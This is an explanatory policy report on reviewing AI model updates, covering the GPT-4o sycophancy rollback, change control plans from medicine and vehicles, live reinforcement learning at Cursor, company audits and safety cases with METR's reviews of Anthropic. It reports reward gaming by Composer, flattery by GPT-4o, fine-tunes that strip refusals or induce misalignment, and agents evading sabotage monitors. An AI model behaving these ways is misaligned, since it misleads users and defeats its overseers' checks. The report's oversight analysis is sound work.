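Suppose a company reviews and releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then edits the system prompt, fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10^20 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Another company trains the model with a further 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table applies a threshold of one third of the original training compute to both companies, although the EU applies it only to companies other than the original developer.

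| Change | Same file | Same lineage | Compute below a third | No material change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Review still applies, unless the hash covers the prompt | Still applies | Still applies | Depends on test results |
| Small fine-tune | New model | Still applies | Still applies | Depends on test results, especially for refusals |
| Maker's reinforcement learning | New model | Still applies | New model | Almost certainly a new model |
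| Other firm's training | New model | Still applies by descent, though the EU's lifecycle covers only the provider's own work | Depends on the starting point | Probably a new model |

The last row depends on which weights the other firm started from and whether it can find out or estimate the compute used to train them. If it started from the original model, the limit is a third of 3 × 10^25, or 10^25. The firm used 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the limit and makes it a provider. If it started from the weights after the maker's reinforcement learning, the original compute is 5 × 10^25 and the limit is about 1.7 × 10^25, so the firm is under it. If it couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 and the firm is over it whichever weights it used.

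The maker's much larger training run doesn't create a new model in the EU. If the maker has signed the code of practice, it would still have to complete a full assessment before offering the retrained version, because the model's capabilities would almost certainly have changed. In California, none of the four changes would require a report. Even if the other firm built on the retrained model, the total would be 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP, below the state's threshold of 10^26.

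Prompt edits and small fine-tunes are the difficult cases. Rules based on lineage and compute automatically allow both without a new review, and a company that ships such changes every week will be reluctant to test each one thoroughly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change can pass a developer's tests and still be a serious mistake, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The model kept its name, and OpenAI considered the update fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it prominently.

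Users soon found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. That could be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model more flattering.

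OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an experiment seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it released the update.

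By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could switch back because it had kept the old weights and ran the model on its own servers. Users of a downloaded model would each have had to switch back themselves.

The file rule would have caught the update, but it would also catch every harmless one. The update didn't change the model's lineage. OpenAI hasn't published the compute it used, but an update of this kind would normally take a tiny share of the original training compute. The fourth answer is right in principle, but OpenAI applied it wrongly because its tests didn't measure the behaviour that changed.

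More tests would help, and OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when test results are good, and would announce subtle updates. Those two promises are probably more valuable, because the next failure is likely to involve something nobody has thought to measure. Experts who talk to a model for an hour can notice that something is wrong without being able to name it. If a review depends on "no material change", their doubts should be enough to reopen it.

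### Large changes from cheap training

The GPT-4o update changed the model's manner. Training that uses little compute can also change a model's abilities, so any rule that uses compute to decide whether a change matters can miss one that does.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compares a range of techniques applied after pre-training with increases in pre-training compute. For each technique, it estimates how much more compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. These gains apply to particular benchmarks, so a fivefold gain in mathematics doesn't mean the whole model improved as much.

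In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model solved 8 problems on a 30-problem mathematics competition. The fine-tuned model solved 15, and 17 when the researchers also controlled how long it reasoned.

At full speed, those chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Qwen's pre-training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24, about 140,000 times as many, so the modification was far below the EU's one-third limit. Much of the skill was probably in the original weights already, and the training taught the model to use it. The worked reasoning also came from one of Google's Gemini models, and the 26 minutes don't include the training of that model. But a reviewer who had tested the original with ordinary prompts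 would have reported much weaker mathematical ability than the model's users had available half an hour later.

Safety training is even easier to undo. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

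Results like these show that it isn't safe to retest only the skill the training targeted. They also weaken the argument for a lower compute limit. A limit high enough to exempt ordinary customers would miss a fine-tune that costs less than a dollar, and a limit of zero is the same as the file rule. A compute limit is better suited to deciding which companies should take on a provider's duties. A reviewer needs at least a few new test results to decide whether the old ones still hold.

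### How small changes add up

By the time of the April failure, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. A developer that compares each update only with the one before can miss the kind of gradual drift that the FAA guards against in aircraft.

Suppose the reviewed version of a model gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of test requests, and each update adds 0.2 percentage points. The developer tests every update on 1,000 requests and compares the result with the previous version's. On average, the reviewed version would give 10 harmful answers and the first update 12. Chance often produces a difference that large, so the update passes, and so will most of the later ones. After ten updates the rate is 3 per cent, three times the reviewed rate. Comparing the tenth update with the reviewed version would show about 30 harmful answers against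 10, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

The developer therefore needs to keep the reviewed version and its test results, and compare every update with them as well as with the version just before it. Keeping the old weights lets the developer run new tests on both the reviewed model and the current one. If somebody invents a good test for sycophancy next year, the developer can find out whether the model has become more sycophantic since the review.

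Compute limits have a similar gap. A firm that trains a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model with another 10^24 FLOP every month would pass a third of the original compute after ten months if the monthly amounts were added up. The EU guidelines define the limit for "the modification" and don't specify whether successive modifications count together. If several firms modified a model in turn, each staying below a third, the last version might have little in common with the reviewed one, although no modifier had become a provider.

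Most updates are meant to change the model, so after a year of improvements it will differ from the reviewed version on almost every benchmark. A rule that reopened the review for any difference would reopen it constantly. The reviewer therefore has to choose in advance a few measures that shouldn't get worse, such as the rate of harmful answers, and a few abilities whose growth should prompt new tests even when the developer welcomes it.

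## Approving changes before they are made

A reviewer who has chosen those measures in advance can also approve some changes before anyone makes them. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and the reviewer examines this plan along with the product. The company can then make any of those changes without further approval, as long as the test results meet the agreed criteria. The review therefore covers the update procedure as well as the current model.

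Reviewers can approve limits on a product's prompts and classifiers, so that later changes to these settings are already approved if they stay within the limits. They can also approve an update procedure that covers new weights, which nobody can inspect during the review because they don't exist yet.

### The FDA's change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for approving changes before they are made. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a maker carry out the changes they describe without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts that a plan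 for AI software should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and each must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on more data of the same kind can qualify, as can supporting another make of scanner. The maker also says how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

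The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The people who train the model must not have access to the test data. The maker sets the pass limits in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version to guard against gradual drift. If a version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan to roll devices back to an earlier version.

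The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The plan must also show which tests cover each change, a link that Boeing lost on the 737 MAX.

The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. The FDA treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so changing the plan usually requires a new application. Makers bring many new devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan.

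One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is particularly relevant to general-purpose AI. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the maker notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without filing a new application, because the plan didn't include it or any way to test it.

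### One authorised device

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA approved a plan for future changes when it first authorised the device. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Several of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

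Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of those details are missing, version 1 handles the case, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients. IMVARIA tested both versions on those same 300 cases, which it had kept out of training.

| Measure | Fixed minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease that it identifies) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
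| Specificity (share of patients without it that it correctly clears) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan also required IMVARIA to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 2 was slightly better on both. But only 83 of the patients had the disease, and version 2's higher sensitivity comes from correctly identifying three more of them, which could easily be chance.

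Adding a whole network is a large change to the software, but it was easy to review because the output stayed the same and doctors already knew how to measure errors. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison fair. But if IMVARIA reuses those patients for many later versions, its developers will gradually learn what passes, even if nobody trains on those cases.

### How many makers use a plan

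Few AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other researchers get higher numbers, though plans are still uncommon on any count. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 in radiology alone for 2025. Those two counts add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over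 three years. Poor records may explain part of the difference, since the radiology review found that the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed for 9 of 34 devices.

Dabek and colleagues say the barriers to wider use of these plans remain unidentified. The public also learns little about some of the plans that exist. About 72 per cent of the plans in their study reported all the recommended elements the researchers looked for. In radiology, the public summaries didn't mention continuous monitoring or what would trigger retraining, so a hospital can't tell from them when to expect a different version.

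The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. The provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes many medical devices, doesn't need a new assessment for changes it defined during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't include this exemption. A proposed reform of the EU's medical-device law would add plans like the FDA's, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

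### Updates to vehicle software

Carmakers update many kinds of software, from entertainment systems to brakes, and couldn't easily list every change in advance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, instead requires an audit of the system that a manufacturer uses to manage updates. Before approving a type of vehicle that can receive updates, the authority checks whether the manufacturer can:

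- identify every software version and confirm that nobody has altered it
- work out which vehicles an update will reach and whether it is compatible with them
- judge whether the update affects any system that an authority has approved, such as the steering
- tell whether the update adds or changes functions that weren't there at approval.

The certificate for the update system lasts at most three years and doesn't approve the updates themselves. When an update affects an approved system enough to change the approval, the manufacturer still needs an extension or a new approval. The audit gives the authority some confidence that the manufacturer will notice when an update requires one.

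Regulation 156 also introduced an identifier, the RXSWIN, that links installed software to its approval. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering software, whose identifier would start with "RX79" because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, followed by the manufacturer's number for that version. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that each identifier covers. An inspector can read the identifier from the vehicle and look up what should be installed.

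The RXSWIN must change when new software leads to an extended or new approval, but unlike a hash, it can stay the same through minor fixes. An AI company could attach a similar identifier to every answer and keep a register of the weights, prompts and classifiers that each identifier covers. Users would then know whether the version they were using was still within its approval.

If an update fails or stops halfway, the regulation also requires the vehicle to return to its previous software or go into a safe state.

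### Why aviation freezes the model

Aviation authorities have started with models that don't keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, because the two need different methods of assurance.

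A manufacturer can still retrain a frozen network by collecting data from flights, training a new version on the ground and submitting it as a design change. Aircraft then fly only with networks that somebody has tested. If aircraft software rewrote itself in flight, the aircraft would soon stop conforming to its type design, and two aircraft of the same type would end up running different software.

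The FDA's written policy is more open to learning in service. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. But in November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that even under the 2025 guidance, a plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning.

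### An illustrative plan for a frontier model

The plan below and its numbers are illustrative. No regulator or company has adopted the plan. It assumes a closed model that the company runs on its own servers.

| Part of the plan | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Prompt edits, compressed builds, and further training that uses no more than 1% of the original training compute in total |
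| Fixed test set | 3,000 harmful requests and 500 agent tasks that an outside reviewer keeps secret, plus the dangerous-capability tests from the original review |
| Pass limits | At most 20 harmful answers to the 3,000 requests; no more failed agent tasks than an agreed number; no dangerous-capability score more than 5 points above the reviewed version's |
| Rollout | 1% of users for two days, 10% for three more, then everyone |
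| Failure before release | The company records the result and doesn't release the update |
| Failure after release | The company restores the last version that passed within an hour and tells the reviewer within a day; a second such failure within 30 days suspends the plan |
| Always needs a new review | A new pre-training run, a new kind of tool or input, the removal of a classifier, publication of the weights, or any change to the plan or its tests |
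| Expiry | Six months after the review |

The limit of 20 harmful answers is meant to keep the true rate below 1 per cent. A model with a rate of exactly 1 per cent would give 30 harmful answers on average, and would get 20 or fewer by luck about 3.5 per cent of the time. If the reviewed model's true rate is 0.5 per cent, or 15 harmful answers on average, an update that left the rate unchanged would still fail about one time in twelve. A company that updated such a model every month would have about one false alarm a year, which is tolerable.

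After a false alarm, the company will want to run the test again. The FDA allows a retest only if the maker finds a cause unrelated to the planned change. The AI plan would need a similar rule, or a company could keep testing until it passed.

Fibresolve's plan has no equivalent of the upper limit on dangerous capabilities, because a diagnostic tool can't be too accurate. A general model can be too good at designing viruses. If an update makes the model much better at biology, the company may have to stop and ask for a new review, even if it wanted the improvement.

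Since even very cheap fine-tuning can remove refusals, the compute limit is only a backstop to the tests.

### Weights updated from live use

The plan assumes occasional updates, but Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can update its coding model, Composer, several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company trains the model with reinforcement learning on real users' responses.

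Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of Composer and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its own tests and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 per cent.

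Cursor had used the method earlier on Tab, its autocomplete model. In September 2025, Cursor said that releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The evidence for a general chatbot is weaker. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, describes weekly improvements to Grok from real-world use in early 2026, but these could have been ordinary releases.

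*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the open weights of Kimi 2.5, and that it ranked third on an index of coding agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had since bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. A frontier developer now owns a company that knows how to train a model from live use, though this doesn't mean Grok 4.5 learns that way.

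The illustrative plan would not work at this pace. Its rollout takes five days, in which time Cursor could produce 24 more checkpoints. At one checkpoint every five hours, there would be about 1,750 a year, and roughly 145 would fail the test for harmful requests even if the model never changed. Wrongly passing a checkpoint is more worrying. A model right at the 1 per cent limit has a 3.5 per cent chance of passing each time, so if the results were independent, one such checkpoint would pass every 28 attempts on average, or about every six days.

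Slowing the updates would undermine the method. Cursor wants its training data to come from the version it is training, because older data makes learning less reliable and increases the chance of pushing a behaviour too far.

A plan for live learning could give every checkpoint a quick check for gross failures and give one checkpoint a week the full set of tests. If the weekly checkpoint failed, the company would return all users to the last weekly checkpoint that had passed. About 34 checkpoints could reach users between full tests. That may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose worst likely failure is bad code, but it would not be for a model close to a dangerous threshold in biology, because a week of exposure could do lasting harm.

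### What live learning can teach a model

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Left unchecked, this would have made edits much rarer. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

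Testing with a fixed set of harmful requests would have missed both problems. A plan for live learning therefore also needs limits on ordinary measures from the live service, such as how often tool calls break, how often requests lead to an edit and how often the model refuses. An unexplained change in any of these would pause training.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model serves real users than in a simulation, because users notice when the work doesn't get done. This seems right for coding, where people quickly discover that a program doesn't run. It is less convincing for advice or conversation, where users may reward flattery, as with GPT-4o.

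If a classifier blocks an answer and the user complains, training on that complaint could count the block as a failure and reward wording that gets past the classifier. The company should leave blocked exchanges out of the reward and keep live feedback out of the classifiers' training. It should also test regularly whether the classifiers have begun to miss more of the model's harmful answers. People might try to steer the model by submitting feedback in bulk, so a plan could limit how much any one account or group of accounts contributes.

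Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. The FDA calls changes like these local adaptations and asks makers to explain which local conditions justify them. An AI company with a hundred customers could have a hundred sets of weights, each changing differently, and testing one would reveal little about the others. The simplest rule would require each set to pass the full tests separately.

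### Abilities that nobody listed

The main objection to applying change plans to frontier models is that medical plans rely on a narrow use and known measures of success. Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one disease. If an update makes it worse, its sensitivity or specificity will fall, and IMVARIA measures both. A general model has no comparable short list of measures, and further training can give it abilities that nobody thought to test.

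The FDA's rule that changes must stay within the intended use helps a great deal with a hospital monitor but very little with a general model, whose intended use includes almost anything a person might ask. In the FDA's example, the maker also happened to notice the monitor's new ability. The developer of a general model might not notice that the model had become much better at finding flaws in industrial control software.

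Plans for approving changes in advance can be too narrow even in medicine. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that they cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI. Frontier developers can usually say what kind of training they will do next, but a reviewer can't work out from "more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks" which abilities will result.

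Broader tests would catch some unexpected abilities. The company could run a few hundred varied benchmarks on every update, including many with no obvious connection to safety, and treat any large unexpected jump in scores as a reason for a new review. Expert testers could also spend a day with the model without a script. But an ability can stay hidden until someone builds the right scaffold. A plan is therefore a much better fit for changes that aren't supposed to add abilities, such as compression, prompt edits and refusal training, than for training meant to make the model better at everything.

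Staged rollout helps with problems that tests miss but users report. Suppose the first 1 per cent of users to get the model have two million conversations in two days. A fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would turn up about 20 times, probably often enough for someone to notice. But people who get help with a weapon don't complain, so rollout is much less useful for catching misuse. The company would have to search the early conversations for it, and a rare misuser may not be in the first 1 per cent.

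**Rollback** limits how long a mistake lasts. OpenAI needed a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. To do this within an hour, a company would probably have to keep the earlier version loaded, together with its prompt, filters and surrounding code. It should also rehearse the switch, because old code can bring back old faults, as xAI found with Grok's instructions in July 2025. With live learning, the company must also discard the data it collected from the faulty version, or the next checkpoint may learn the same fault.

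Rollback can't take back an answer that someone has already copied or undo what an agent has done on other people's computers, and it doesn't work at all for published weights. The harder a failure would be to reverse, the more testing a company should do before release.

**Expiry dates** account for tests becoming outdated. A set of harmful requests written in January won't include a jailbreak invented in April. Six months is long compared with the time between frontier releases, but much shorter than the three years for which a carmaker's update system is certified. Even an update system can need revision before its certificate expires. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), regulators discussed a proposal in September 2025 to record which version of Regulation 156 each certificate was issued under, because newer requirements might force manufacturers to change their systems.

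When a plan expires, the reviewer should test the current model as if it were new and look for abilities outside the original list. The reviewer should still compare the results with those of the first reviewed version, so that drift doesn't build up from one renewal to the next. The company should also supply a record of every change it made under the plan, as the FDA recommends makers do in their next application.

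## Reviewing the developer instead of the model

A reviewer who approves an update procedure relies on the company to run the tests honestly, keep the logs and restore the old version when something fails. Some researchers think the company should be the main thing under review, with tests of its models as one part of the evidence.

The legal version of this idea is entity-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for it partly by objecting to compute thresholds. They propose that a feature of the company, such as its annual spending, should decide whether the rules apply, and that officials should then often examine the company's practices rather than the properties of one model.

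A law can use a company-based trigger without imposing company-wide duties, or the reverse. For example, it could cover every company that spends more than a billion dollars a year on AI but only require each one to submit its new models for testing. California's SB 53 covers developers based on training compute and requires those above a revenue threshold to also follow a company-wide safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a company-based trigger, but they think a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

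### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that models change so quickly that it is hard for a law to require disclosures for each new one. They suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and on how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial extra risk of severe harm. This requirement would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new product, though somebody would still have to judge which decisions are major.

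The next premise is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, which the government could use to build powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent this. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. A reviewer could test each one separately, find neither very worrying, and miss what the agent could do with the weaker model's help.

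The last premise is that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators without technical training can follow which firms are at the frontier and roughly what they spend. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. Basing coverage on spending would also avoid giving companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which they would have if finding one brought them under the law.

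This last premise supports the trigger better than it supports reviewing practices. The list of frontier companies may be fairly stable, but their procedures change. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A review of procedures can go out of date too, though probably more slowly than a test of one snapshot.

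Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A drug's maker usually can't make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each drug. A hosted AI model is more like the financial product, since the company can change the model's prompt or lose control of its weights at any time. The contrast between banks and drugs is imperfect, because drug regulators also inspect factories. Published weights, which the developer can't recall, are more like the drug.

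A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, an evasion would be easy to spot. Another worry is that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. A small firm that fine-tunes a strong open model for biology, for example, would spend nowhere near $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may be inadequate on their own if abilities spread this way, and say they have no very good answer for the risks those rules would miss.

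### What an auditor would inspect

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes how such a review could work in practice. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

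- people deliberately misusing the company's systems, for instance for cyberattacks
- systems behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or user data, and tampering with them
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction or the encouragement of self-harm.

For each of these, the auditors would look at the company's software, computing hardware and governance. They might need to interview staff and see model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. How much access they need would depend on the scope of the audit and how much confidence its readers need. Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Findings at the lowest level mainly concern a particular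 system.

Suppose, for example, that a company says it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An auditor couldn't check that with only a login, but with the computing cluster's records could pick 200 agent sessions at random and look for each one in the monitoring logs. If all 200 are there, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1.5 per cent of sessions. The auditor has to draw the sample, because the company could otherwise choose sessions it knew were covered. Records of processor use would also help the auditor find agents running outside the official system.

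Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when one stops being true. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get periodic deep reviews. A new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor the live service for changes. This resembles the change plans discussed above but covers the whole company.

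Evaluators have begun to do parts of this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June, METR (2026) concluded that periodically assessing a company was more promising than reviewing a single model when it is deployed to the public.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses recent failures to make the same case. Tests of a final checkpoint would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face breach. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo wants evaluators inside the company with the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving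 a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its results.

### The safety case as the reviewed object

An auditor with an employee's access could read for years without reaching a conclusion. A safety case makes the task manageable. The company argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and the reviewer looks for flaws in that argument. The reviewer is then examining a set of claims about the weights and the company, rather than the weights themselves or the company as a whole.

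As a short illustration, suppose a company wants its staff to use an AI agent to write internal software:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | This use is very unlikely to lead to serious sabotage by the agent |
| Evidence | In staged tests, a monitor caught 90 per cent of sabotage attempts |
| Conditions of use | Every session passes through the monitor, and the agent can't reach the code that trains the next model |
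| Reasons to reopen the case | Further training, a new tool, a change to the monitor, or a real incident that the monitor missed |

If serious sabotage takes three separate steps, and the monitor independently misses each one 10 per cent of the time, all three will escape it only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If an auditor then finds that 2 per cent of sessions never reach the monitor, the overall figure rises to about 2.1 per cent, some twenty times higher, even though the weights and the monitor are the same. It would be higher still if the agent could tell which sessions had no monitor. The 0.1 per cent figure is also optimistic because it assumes the misses are independent, and an agent that fools a monitor once will probably fool it again.

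When the company trains the agent further, it has to repeat the staged tests, since the new version may be better at hiding what it does. The company may be able to reuse its evidence that the agent can't reach the training code, as long as nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

A developer can also specify in advance which later models a case covers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but according to METR (2025), which reviewed the report, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope. During the review, METR obtained more non-public evidence, and both the report and the review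 were revised several times.

Anthropic's August 2026 report is much longer, at 186 pages. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. Some concern the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Others concern the company's defences, such as the claim that harm from misalignment it already knows about would probably be mitigated. An appendix describes the monitoring, sandboxes and code reviews meant to mitigate such harm.

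The most ambitious claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment throughout without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training of these models, and alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if models recognise when they are being tested, both the earlier models and the latest ones might have looked fine despite being misaligned. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

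A case that covers the company can also reveal failures that no test of the weights would find. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. The rating for misalignment also rose from "very low" to "low".

### METR's review of October 2026

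*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review for METR, examines whether that "low" is justified. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight because they began before METR received its wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

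The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

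Readers need to know why METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, because they can learn very little about the next model from the agreement alone. If good monitoring kept the risk low, the conclusion might still hold for a somewhat stronger model. But if the model's limited ability kept it low, each gain in ability reduces the safety margin, and a method that can't detect higher risk won't show when the margin is gone.

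METR reached a similar result when it looked more deeply at another part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had also criticised the corresponding section of the February report, which it thought didn't adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. So a company can revise its argument in response to criticism without changing the model.

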